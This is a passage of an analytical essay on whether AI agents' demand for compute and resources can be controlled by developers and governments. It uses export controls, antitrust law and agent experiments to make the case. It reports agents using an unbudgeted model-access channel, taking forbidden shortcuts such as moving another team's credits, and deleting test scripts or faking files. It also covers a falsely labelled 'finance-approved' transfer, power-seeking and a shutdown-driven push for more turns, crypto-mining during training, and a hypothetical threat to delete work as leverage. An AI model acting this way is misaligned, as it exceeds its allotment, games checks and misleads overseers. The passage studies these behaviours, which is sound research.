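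Such a vote can stop a building, and the developer can lose more than the price of a new plot, because a usable site also needs a large power connection, permits and equipment, all of which take time to arrange. But the developer can look for another site. Anthropic's five sites belong to several companies and are in several power markets, and work on them proceeds in parallel. After the votes, OpenAI vowed to build more data centres, according to a headline that Landymore links to. Better chips also let a developer run more agents in the buildings it already has. The votes therefore support the claim that people can govern a developer's acquisitions, but only one place at a time and for reasons that have little to do with what the AI does.

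Since 19 November, a US export control has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, even when the data centres are outside China. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), The Business Times cites unnamed sources who said that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to these data centres entirely.

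Enforcement of chip export controls is imperfect. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of chip smuggling. Chinese companies also make their own chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses Huawei chips, and Epoch AI estimated that it has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

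The export controls have left Chinese developers with less compute, but they want as much as before. This is the best evidence that moving acquisition to institutions lets governments control it. Chips are physical goods that few companies can make, and a government can require a licence from anyone who sells or rents them. But the US government chose this limit to hold back a rival country, and it does not restrict American developers, who may even find chips easier to get when Chinese buyers cannot bid for them.

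All developers face a shortage of compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion that year and still not have enough compute to meet demand. The cost per unit of compute was falling fast, but usage rose faster, so total spending kept climbing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the main bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into a finished part. By 2026 memory made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% at the start of 2024.

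Anthropic's compute spending cannot keep growing fourfold a year for long while new capacity grows 2.5-fold, unless the company keeps taking a larger share or paying higher prices. The industry as a whole has less room to outgrow supply. Epoch AI noted in May that capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, and that accelerating the production of compute much further would require dramatic economic changes. A shortage limits purchases without anyone deciding to stop buying, and it gives developers a reason to reserve capacity years ahead. It would limit an acquisitive agent just as much, so it is weak evidence for either view.

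### Whether rivals could agree to buy less

Anthropic tried some restraint on its own. In December 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accused some unnamed rivals of "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, and in February he said that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of them. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025. For a time investors seemed to approve. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported in April that OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its shares. But the newsletter writer taekim argued in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic would suffer for having underestimated how much compute it would need.

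By the autumn Anthropic's compute spending was growing faster than OpenAI's. Its revenue had grown fourteenfold in a year, which gave it a good commercial reason to spend more, so the reversal doesn't prove that competition forced it to. But it suggests that a company's caution only weakly limits its demand for compute when customers are asking for more.

A simple contest shows why an agreement might do better, and why it would be hard to keep. Suppose two developers compete for customers worth 100 units, and each wins a share equal to its share of their combined compute. A developer that buys $x$ while its rival buys $y$ gains

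$$\frac{100x}{x+y} - x.$$

If each developer does the best it can against the other, both buy 25 units and gain 25. If both agreed to buy only 12.5, they would still split the customers equally, but each would gain 37.5. A developer that broke the agreement and bought about 23 units would gain about 42, leaving its rival with about 23. Each would therefore benefit from the agreement, but would gain more by breaking it while the other kept to it. Cheating would be difficult to hide if it required a new gigawatt data centre, but easier if the developer could rent capacity in several old ones.

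The same numbers show why such agreements are suspect under competition law. The two developers would raise their profits by half just by competing less, and customers might get worse models as a result. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on roughly these grounds. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

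Public statements fall far short of a signed limit on chips, and the suit may fail, but it can still discourage the talks that a real limit would require. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to let companies hold safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. If that reading is right, legal uncertainty gives Anthropic a reason to continue at full speed.

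A government could avoid the legal difficulty by imposing a limit itself, since companies that obey a law aren't colluding. The limit would also spare each developer the fear that rivals subject to it would cheat. US export rules show that the government can restrict who gets advanced chips, but it sets no comparable limit on how much compute an American developer may buy at home.

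## Whether AI agents keep to the resources they are given

Taxes, votes and export controls can restrain an AI agent only if it keeps to the resources its developer bought. Supporters of the breakdown view think a capable agent will not. They can accept that a chess engine never acquires hardware, because it has no way to do so. But an agent that can use networks, accounts and login credentials has many ways to acquire resources, and they expect it to use them if that would help with its task.

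An AI agent can acquire resources in the course of normal work, without breaking in anywhere. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's ordinary requests can return a credential, register an account or start a machine in a cloud company's data centre. The agent may have permission for the request and still end up with more than its developer intended. For example, a request for a cloud machine may produce one that can only read the files for the task, while the same request elsewhere produces one with the powers of a much broader account.

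Experiments on whether AI agents keep to the resources they are given measure different things. Overspending means using more of a permitted resource than the agent was allotted. Unauthorised use means using any amount of a resource the institution didn't allot to the agent. Accumulation for later means gathering resources the present task doesn't need in order to have them afterwards.

A violinist who keeps a borrowed Stradivari a year too long has overspent, while one who takes a second violin from the foundation's store without permission, even for one evening, has made unauthorised use of it. Overspending may only be bad planning. Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments are most alarming when they concern accumulation, because an agent that gathers resources without limit leaves less for everyone else.

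### Money left over

In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a fixed budget of $500 per run to improve a small language model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Each agent could change the model's training data, its training settings and the software that connected it to its tools. The agent paid for training, trial tests and examples written by a stronger model. Six agents each worked on five benchmarks.

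The last column below shows what fraction of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score each agent closed, averaged over the five benchmarks.

| Agent | Spent, out of $2,500 | Share of allotment | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2,083.50 | 83.3% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $1,910.39 | 76.4% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,342.53 | 53.7% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $1,095.60 | 43.8% | 43% |
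| GPT-6.1 Sol | $861.75 | 34.5% | 33% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $161.73 | 6.5% | 21% |

Together the agents left about half of their money unspent, and they rarely came near the limit. They could not have overspent by much, because the platform checked the balance before every request and stopped all paid work once the money ran out. Meng and colleagues also gave Opus 5 and Astra $1,000 for each of two benchmarks, and none of those four runs spent the full amount. On one of the benchmarks, Opus 5 spent $868.65 instead of $440.11, and the resulting system scored six percentage points lower.

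Bostrom's paperclip agent would have spent the rest of its budget on more checks. An agent in RSIGym couldn't keep unspent dollars, so the only downside of another check was the time it took. Yet on two benchmarks, GPT-6 Sol submitted a system without completing a single trial test of it. It had the money and permission to test more, and doing so would probably have helped, since it finished last overall.

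This is good evidence that current agents don't automatically use everything available to them, but weaker evidence that they will stay that way. GPT-6 Sol seems to have stopped early out of poor judgement, and a better researcher would have tested more. The two Claude models spent the most and closed the largest shares of the gap, though DeepSeek's agent came close to them for about half the money. Each agent ran only once on each benchmark, so chance could account for some of these differences.

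### Teaching an agent to stay within a budget

Agents exceed their budgets when nothing stops them. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, told agents their total and remaining budget at every turn but let them continue past the limit. The agents were two small Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Most of the work used AppWorld, where an agent writes code to carry out requests in simulated apps. The budget was a number of turns, calls to the apps, or generated tokens (short pieces of text).

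Before any further training, the larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its attempts. It finished the task within a budget of 36 turns in 37% of attempts, and the smaller model did so in 19%. After ordinary training that rewarded only success, the agents were still poor at keeping to their budgets. An agent that plans its turns badly will often run out before it finishes, so we don't need a convergent incentive to explain these results.

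Lamb and colleagues then compared ten ways of rewarding agents for keeping to the budget. Let $B$ be the stated budget and $C$ what the agent spends. Let $R$ be 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it fails. The simplest reward, called Gate, counts a success only if it comes within budget:

$$\text{Gate} = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } C \le B \\ 0 & \text{if } C > B. \end{cases}$$

A stricter version, Gate-Neg, replaces the 0 for overspending with −1. The change matters most near the limit. Suppose an agent could stop now and fail, or continue with probability $p$ of finishing in time and otherwise overspend. Under Gate, stopping earns 0 and continuing earns $p$ on average, so the agent has nothing to lose by continuing. Under Gate-Neg, continuing earns

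$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1,$$

which is better than stopping only if $p$ exceeds one half.

The results fit this reasoning. Agents trained with Gate-Neg generally kept to their budgets best, but they completed fewer tasks within budget. On average, their success rate was 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 points for Gate. Lamb and colleagues suspected that the penalty made agents hesitate near the limit. Agents trained with a more complicated reward, based on how often and by how much they exceeded their budgets, had the smallest average gap, 2.9 points.

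Cutting agents off at the limit during training worked less well than Gate, by an average of 7.6 points. Gate lets an agent exceed the limit in training and then withholds the reward, so the agent can learn from what it did after the limit, which an agent that always stops there cannot do. RSIGym's hard limit controlled how much agents used, but this comparison suggests that such a limit is not the best way to teach them to use resources well.

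Training also made the agents use their turns more efficiently. Agents trained with three of the better rewards made about 1.9 app calls per turn when they had only ten turns, and about 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32. Agents trained only to succeed made about one call per turn whatever their budget. Omohundro predicted this efficiency in agents with limited resources, although these agents learned it from a reward designed for the purpose. The improvement carried over to budgets the agents had not seen in training, to harder tasks and to a different benchmark, but no method produced perfect compliance.

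This is the best answer to the breakdown view as far as overspending goes. It provides little evidence about unauthorised use, because the agents had no second account to draw on. The reward also depends on $C$, which includes only measured spending, so training penalises the agent only for using measured resources. An agent that learned to economise might therefore become more inclined to use unmeasured ones. Lamb and colleagues did not test this, but the possibility is a reason to train against unauthorised use separately.

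### Six cents outside the budget

One RSIGym run did involve an unmeasured resource. Shortly after the run began, Claude Opus 5 found a way to send requests to other AI models without paying from its budget. It used the access provided for running the agent itself, which Meng and colleagues paid for separately. It checked its balance before and after each request and saw no change.

The agent sent requests to about 14 models and received 15 successful replies, worth about $0.06 at list prices, before Meng and colleagues, alerted by a separate monitoring agent, stopped the run. They excluded the run from their results.

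The agent was almost certainly not short of money, since six cents is about 0.01% of its allotment. It more likely used the other channel for variety, because the rules allowed it only one model as a source of training examples and the other channel offered several. More money would not have removed that reason. The requests also cost the agent almost nothing, and in the earlier win-probability example, no allotment was large enough to remove the incentive to acquire more once doing so was free.

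This use was unauthorised, but the agent didn't exceed its budget and showed no sign of storing anything for later. The run ended before the agent submitted a system, so we don't know whether it would have used the other models in its work or was only finding out what it could access.

Meng and colleagues reported that their monitoring detected no similar case in 41 other runs. In one of these, which had no public internet access, the agent attempted a connection that the network rules blocked. These are small numbers from one platform, but they show that a generous allotment doesn't reliably keep an agent to authorised resources.

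### When the official route fails

An early example of agents breaking the rules comes from chess. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told language models to win against a chess engine. According to the summary in *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), agents that were losing cheated by manipulating the game and disabling their opponent.

Unlike a chess engine, these agents had access to the computer running the game, and being told to win gave them a reason to use it. MacIntyre's child who plays for candy has much the same reason to cheat. The experiment shows unauthorised use of a computer by agents that could not win honestly, but not resource acquisition, because cheating gained them a result in the game and no extra money or compute.

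Azarm and colleagues found similar cheating in newer models outside chess, though they did not repeat the chess experiment. After failing for 15 turns to set up a server, GPT-5.2 deleted the script that tested its work. GPT-5 mini made fake files to satisfy a test. Grok 4 Fast usually gave up on a hard task after four or five turns and almost never cheated. It completed at most 43% of its tasks, compared with up to 75% for GPT-5.2. An agent that gives up easily has less reason to look for a way around the rules, but developers are trying to build agents that persist.

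Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested what makes an agent take a forbidden shortcut. They wrote seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. Two concern resources. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud credits, and the agent can either scale services down and ask for an extension or move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In the other, the agent has to submit a job to a GPU cluster before a deadline and could use a higher-priority account that nobody assigned to it.

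Ten models attempted each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 attempts. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them (5.1%). Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave the counts for the first and last conditions below, and the other counts follow from the total and the differences they reported.

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 attempts |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
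| Same, but someone is watching | 6 |
| Same, but the task is critical | 4 |
| Critical task with existential language | 3 |
| Vague rule about the shortcut | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The overall rate of 5.1% is a little misleading because it includes 18 cases in which the rules permitted the shortcut and combines conditions with very different rates. In the four conditions that clearly forbade the shortcut and left the official route open, agents took the shortcut in only 17 of 840 attempts, or 2%. When the official route was blocked, the rate was nearly 18%.

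Telling an agent that the task was critical made no difference, as the inequality from the start of this discussion would predict. When the official route was open, agents completed almost 99% of their tasks, so the shortcut added almost nothing to the chance of success. $V(x+r)$ was therefore barely larger than $V(x)$, however much the task mattered. When the official route was blocked, $V(x)$ fell to nearly zero and the shortcut became the only way to finish.

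These results support the defusing view when the institution supplies enough for the task and count against it when the institution supplies too little. But they don't support a strong version of the breakdown view. Even with the official route blocked, agents did not use the shortcut in 173 of 210 attempts, and most tasks went unfinished. In one pair of attempts with a shortage of 500 credits, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortage and stopped.

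The number of cases varied widely by model. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. These results don't show how the successors to those two models behave. Claude Opus 5, a later model from the same developer as Opus 4.6, was the model that went outside its budget in RSIGym, on a different kind of task and with the official route open.

Few of the shortcuts came from ignorance of the rules. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues examined the records of all 86 cases and judged that 83 were shortcuts aimed at completing the task. In 74 of those the agent had first tried the official route, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document stating the limits before it acted. Some agents then misreported what they had done. Gemini Flash, for example, described an unapproved transfer as "finance-approved". Such false reports make it harder for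 an institution to hold an agent to its allotment, even if the agent didn't mean to deceive.

A follow-up with the two Gemini models suggests some simple remedies. With the official route blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts. Reminding them of the policy, stating the boundary in the instructions, and giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck each reduced this to 4 of 18. Most of the remaining cases involved the cloud credits, where a transfer tool was still available and would solve the problem at once.

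### Taking more than the task needs

In SysAdmin, Azarm and colleagues put seven language models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and looked for what they called power-seeking, which includes acquiring resources, evading oversight and resisting shutdown beyond what a task requires. They chose tasks that the agent could complete without doing any of these. Each model did a series of ten tasks ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 400 tasks.

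Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the records and flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks as power-seeking. Human reviewers confirmed 40 of those, or 1.4% of all tasks. After correction, the rate for individual models ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To check that the judge could recognise the behaviour, Azarm and colleagues told an agent to seek power in 40 further runs, and the judge flagged every one.

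The judge may still have missed subtler cases. The human reviewers checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge labeled harmless and assumed that the rest were harmless too. If 1% of them involved power-seeking, there would be about 27 more cases beyond the 40.

Even a small rate matters for an agent that does many tasks. If each task independently carried a 1.4% chance of power-seeking, the chance of at least one case in fifty tasks would be

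$$1 - (1 - 0.014)^{50} \approx 0.51.$$

In SysAdmin, the judge flagged 1.0% of tasks that took five turns or fewer and 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20, so agents misbehaved more often on tasks that were hard for them. The pattern was clear within only two of the individual models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2.

Some of these cases also look more like confusion than ambition. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of later tasks and sometimes started on them without instructions, guessing from the names what they required. Azarm and colleagues thought such mistakes had increased its score. An agent can use up resources on work nobody asked for without any plan to gain power.

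The four conditions made little difference. In some runs, Azarm and colleagues warned agents that they would be terminated if they passed too few tests, that someone would review their work for shortcuts, or both. The judge flagged 14 tasks with no warning, 7 with only the termination threat, 15 with only the review warning, and 15 with both. If the threat had triggered a general drive for self-preservation, we would expect more flagged tasks, though the numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect.

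Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat in one way, often going back to repair earlier tasks when its pass rate fell below the required 70%. It openly said why it did this. It was using extra turns to stay in operation, which is close to what Omohundro predicted. But it finished its assigned task first, and it never hid its actions or gave itself greater powers.

### Cryptocurrency on the training machines

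One report of an agent taking resources comes from a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how the team built ROME, an open-source agent that writes and runs code. The paper is mainly about training methods, but its safety section reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining.

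The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. It then checked its training records and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which an agent was using tools and running code. It concluded that the agent had opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer, and reported that graphics processors meant for training had mined cryptocurrency. No prompt contained instructions to do this, and the tasks didn't require it.

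Press accounts went further. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* called the mining a "side hustle", and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked it to "convergent instrumental goals". Oramas (2026) wrote in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* that ROME had apparently decided that more compute and money would help it with its tasks.

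The team had not reported any such decision. It called the events "instrumental side effects" of using tools during reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its results. "Instrumental" could mean that mining was a means to the agent's goal, or only that it happened while the agent used its tools. The team's description of the incident omits how much the agent mined and who received the coins.

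The mining seems unlikely to have served the task. To benefit, the agent would have had to earn coins, exchange them for something useful and use that before the episode ended. According to *Let It Flow*, the stage of training in which agents carry out tasks may last hundreds of seconds. The immediate effect of mining was also to divert processors from the team's training. An agent could still mine for a mistaken reason, or because training had accidentally reinforced a useless habit, but neither would show that it had correctly seen money as a means to its goal.

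The agent may not have chosen to mine. A reader replying to sfv, in *sfv s shortform*, suggested that the agent had installed malicious software and that an outside attacker was responsible for the mining. The remote-access connection fits this suggestion, because an outsider would find it very useful, while an agent already running inside Alibaba Cloud would have little use for it. The team's records link the mining to the agent's use of tools, but they would show the same link whether the agent wrote a mining program or unwittingly installed one.

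A later statement on X, which readers attributed to Alibaba, gave a third explanation, that a model investigating abnormal processor use in a security exercise had simulated a miner to create a suspicious process. If so, the mining served the task indirectly and acquired nothing. But the statement placed the incident inside an isolated test environment, while *Let It Flow* described behaviour outside the intended environment, so the two accounts may not describe the same event.

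The agent may not have been ROME. The report of the incident appears in the section on gathering training examples, for which the team used several language models, but the report also attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning. The incident is good evidence that running an agent can lead to unauthorised use of the institution's compute, but poor evidence that the agent wanted resources. It would be accumulation only if the agent meant to keep the proceeds, and nobody has shown that it did.

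### Keeping something for later

The agents in most of these experiments, like Drexler's translation service, had little later work to prepare for. In RSIGym, agents could not keep unspent money after the run ended. Lamb and colleagues gave each attempt its own budget, so an agent could not save turns from an easy task for a hard one.

SysAdmin came closer. The ten tasks in a series took place on one computer and in one continuous conversation, and the agent could see the names of upcoming tasks, so it could have stored tools or data for them. The judge's scores for resource acquisition averaged only 0.87%, before any correction by human reviewers. GPT-5 mini had the highest average, at 3.7%. The category also covered exploring the network and collecting unnecessary data, so hoarding for later use was presumably rarer than these scores suggest.

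Another task in Instrumental Choices tested whether an agent would accumulate information. The agent answered customer-support requests and could leave hidden notes for its future sessions instead of using the approved handover system. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recorded only 13 shortcuts in 960 attempts across this task and three others, including the one with the high-priority account. The other 73 shortcuts came from three more tasks, including the one with the cloud credits.

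These studies therefore provide less evidence of accumulation than of the other behaviours, and they were also least able to detect it. A SysAdmin task lasted at most 25 turns, so a whole series had no more than 250. Azarm and colleagues thought this might be too short for convergent incentives to appear and proposed experiments lasting days or weeks.

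## Whether the division survives when the performer can influence or join the institution

An agent can also get more compute without taking it, by influencing how much the institution gives it. It may do such good work that people want more of that work, or it may ask for more compute. The institution may also give it the job of finding or allocating compute. None of this breaks a rule, so experiments that count forbidden shortcuts won't detect it.

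### Earning more by performing well

Grietzer's AI mathematician may gain resources only by impressing people with excellent work, so that work has to bring in enough resources. An appendix to the essay in The Gradient makes this a condition on training. Suppose developers reward an agent for the quality of its acts, and good acts depend on some kind of capital, such as skill or reputation. Seeking power in general might build that capital faster than excellent acts do. Some excellent acts must then roughly make up the difference by creating capital that is useful for further excellence.

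Grietzer gives the example of an actor. One way to achieve great acting is to become President of the United States and go into the theatre afterwards, when great directors will be eager to help. Another is to start in a regional theatre after high school, act well, and work with better directors as one's skills and reputation grow. The regional route meets the condition because each good performance makes the next one more likely.

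The two routes also leave the actor with different kinds of influence. A former president's influence would help with almost any goal, which makes it the kind of resource the convergent incentive concerns, while a respected stage actor's influence is mostly limited to the theatre. A developer could use this difference by rewarding an agent's good work with better tools for the same work instead of money it can spend on anything.

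In chess, players excel long before they earn much from it. Gukesh became India's top-ranked player without a sponsor, and equally gifted children with poorer parents may have given up. Violinists who apply to borrow a Stradivari are better served, because the lenders judge them largely on their playing. A performer whose best work brings in too little has a reason to look for resources elsewhere, so the institution has to notice good work early.

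Supporters may also pay for something other than excellence. Grietzer imagines a billionaire who promises $100 billion to research mathematics if Jacob Lurie, a leading mathematician, does some long division by hand. Long division is mathematics, so an agent that restricts itself to mathematical actions could still choose it. It isn't excellent mathematics, but it would do more for the subject than any theorem Lurie could prove that afternoon. Grietzer treats this as an exception to ordinary circumstances, but milder versions are common, as when Haydn wrote for the baryton because his prince played it.

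AI agents already receive more compute as they become more useful. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of agents a day at list prices, according to *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026). By October the median was $2,400, according to a report with the same main title (OpenAI, November 2026). That is two doublings in about two months, consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

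The agents improved over the same period. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports estimates that between March and October, their success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents.

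Researchers gave the agents more compute because the work was worth more to them, as the relocation view predicts. This could happen without any agent wanting compute. The arrangement is safe as long as people can tell good work from work that only looks good.

Grietzer gives the example of a government that tries to promote democracy by force. It sets up a secret police to find and kill opponents of democracy, and increases their funding whenever they convincingly report finding one. The police then have a reason to report more opponents whether or not there are any, and may come to distort the government's whole effort. An AI agent that reports on its own results is in a similar position. We have seen a Gemini model describe an unapproved transfer as "finance-approved".

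### Asking for more

Haydn's letter about the oboes was an ordinary request, which left the decision to the prince. Fischer put pressure on the organisers by staying away from Reykjavik.

The difference lies in what changes the supplier's mind. Let $b$ be the benefit the supplier expects from providing more, and $k$ the cost. Without pressure, the supplier should agree if $b > k$. A request may give the supplier information that changes $b$. Pressure adds some damage $d$ that the supplier will suffer if it refuses, so that it agrees whenever

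$$b + d > k.$$

Suppose an agent has a task worth $100 to the supplier and asks for another $50 of compute. The supplier thinks the compute would give a 30% chance of success, which is worth $30, so it refuses. If the agent shows that the work is nearly done and the chance is really 70%, the compute is worth $70 and the supplier should pay. If the agent instead threatens to delete $40 of finished work, the expected benefit plus the avoided loss, $b + d$, also comes to $70, and the supplier pays for compute it had good reason to refuse. If the agent falsely claims a 70% chance, the supplier pays $50 for compute worth $30 and loses $20 on average.

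A request is therefore ordinary if it is truthful and the supplier can refuse without being worse off than before the agent asked. A request is harder to classify when the agent has started more work than its budget can finish. The agent threatens nobody, but if the supplier refuses, the half-finished work will go to waste. The agent might do this on purpose or because it plans badly.

Bad planning is common. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether five language models knew how much budget they needed. The tasks included box-pushing puzzles, repairs to real software and running a warehouse. In the main procedure, a model first worked without a budget constraint while the researchers recorded what it spent. They then showed the model its own record up to some point and asked it either to give a range for what it still needed or to declare the task impossible. For a successful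 attempt, a range that contained the true figure scored higher the narrower it was. If the model needed 1,000 more tokens, for example, a range of 800 to 1,200 scored

$$1 - \frac{1200 - 800}{1000} = 0.6,$$

and a range that missed 1,000 scored nothing.

In all twenty combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the resources needed more often than they overestimated them. On attempts that eventually failed, they still put feasibility above 70% after using 60% of the budget, and usually identified the failure only in its last fifth. Skill at a task was only weakly related to skill at estimating the resources it needed.

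An agent like this can mislead its supplier even when it is honest, because it asks for too little, soon has to ask again, and asks for more on tasks it should abandon. Stopping attempts when the model classified them as impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed attempts and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Training raised a small model's accuracy at judging whether a task was feasible from 25.5% to about 90%. Its estimated ranges still contained the true figure at most 47% of the time, so a supplier would be wise to make its own estimate.

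Lin and colleagues asked the models for estimates but didn't let them request anything. Other experimenters also rule out requests. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives an agent one graphics processor, a time budget and a budget for calls to a language model. The call budget also covers the calls that power the agent, which closes the gap that Claude Opus 5 found in RSIGym. The run stops when either budget is used up, and the agent must not wait for input from a user, so an agent that needs more resources can only stop or break the rules.

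There is some evidence that agents behave better when they can report a problem. In the experiment with office tasks, two Gemini models took far fewer forbidden shortcuts once they had an approved way to report being stuck. We can't infer from this how agents would argue for a larger budget if arguing could get them one.

An institution that allows requests will probably want to limit them. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tests such a limit on questions to users. The agent may ask a fixed number of optional questions, and the system refuses any more. Steps that the rules require, such as confirming a consequential action, don't count towards the limit. A developer could also limit how often an agent may ask for more compute, while letting it report at any time that it is running out. The agent might respond by asking for more each time. Since agents tend to underestimate what they need, that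 could make their requests more accurate.

### Finding compute for Google

AlphaEvolve, a system built by Google DeepMind, has done a limited kind of supply work. Language models propose changes to code, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Google used it to improve Borg, the software that assigns tasks to machines in its data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are still free, those processors can't be used. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for placing tasks.

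Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* explains that this compute was stranded capacity, so Google already owned it. Google Cloud later repeated the 0.7% figure, as did AlgeriaTech in an account of a May 2026 report on AlphaEvolve's impact. That account adds that AlphaEvolve doubled the training speed of a model at the payments company Klarna. Neither source gives a new measurement of the compute saving, so the repetition is weak evidence that it has lasted.

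The 0.7% saving is large in absolute terms, but it would equal less than three days' growth if Google's compute grew 2.6-fold a year, as the industry's recently did. AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used to train Google's Gemini models, cutting their training time by 1%, according to *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math*. Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, so it has slightly improved its own supply.

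This is the most encouraging example for the defusing view. AlphaEvolve did part of the institution's work, but people chose the problem and Google decides what to run on the recovered machines. The system's score didn't depend on who got the capacity. It produced a simple rule, which engineers can inspect for signs that it improperly favours some tasks. The system is much more like one of Drexler's bounded services than a fundraiser.

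### Agents in the research organisation

Agents that do AI research have a wider job. OpenAI classified the text its coding agents produced by six phases of research: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The "decide" phase includes choosing where to allocate resources, which is the institution's part of the division. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' text. OpenAI also said that people set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems.

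Anthropic has a similar division. It found that in a typical coding session, people make most decisions about what to do, and Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. The company also holds daily meetings to allocate compute among different uses, according to its finance chief, Krishna Rao, cited in podcastalpha's *Anthropic is Winning*.

The amount of text is a poor measure of influence, however. A one-line recommendation to extend a training run is much shorter than the code for the run but may commit far more compute. Agents are also good at work that informs such decisions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs, against 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A manager who continues a run because an agent reports that it is going well still makes the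 decision, but relies mostly on the agent's report.

Agents are beginning to contribute ideas as well. Researchers at OpenAI credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The figure is based partly on Claude's own ratings, so the performer helps judge how far it has joined the institution.

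Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish this kind of figure together with measures of compute allocation and of how well people oversee agents. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators check the figures. The evaluators would need to know who drafted an allocation as well as who approved it.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a future Anthropic considers possible, in which AI systems improve themselves fully and only compute limits the pace. The division would be hardest to maintain in that future, because more compute would help the agents with almost everything they did, and they might also be writing the plans for how much compute to buy.

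So far, the institution can overrule its agents. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training, then restored it with many more restrictions. In August, it restricted where researchers could run the Astra model, and within a week the compute allocated to Astra-class training fell by 59.2%. Compute for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss.

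These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the compute in question and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI took compute away from one group of agents very quickly, but then found other uses for nearly all of it. The episode supports both the defusing view's claim that an institution can control an agent's allotment and the relocation view's claim that this control does little to reduce what the institution wants.

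### An agent that pays its own way

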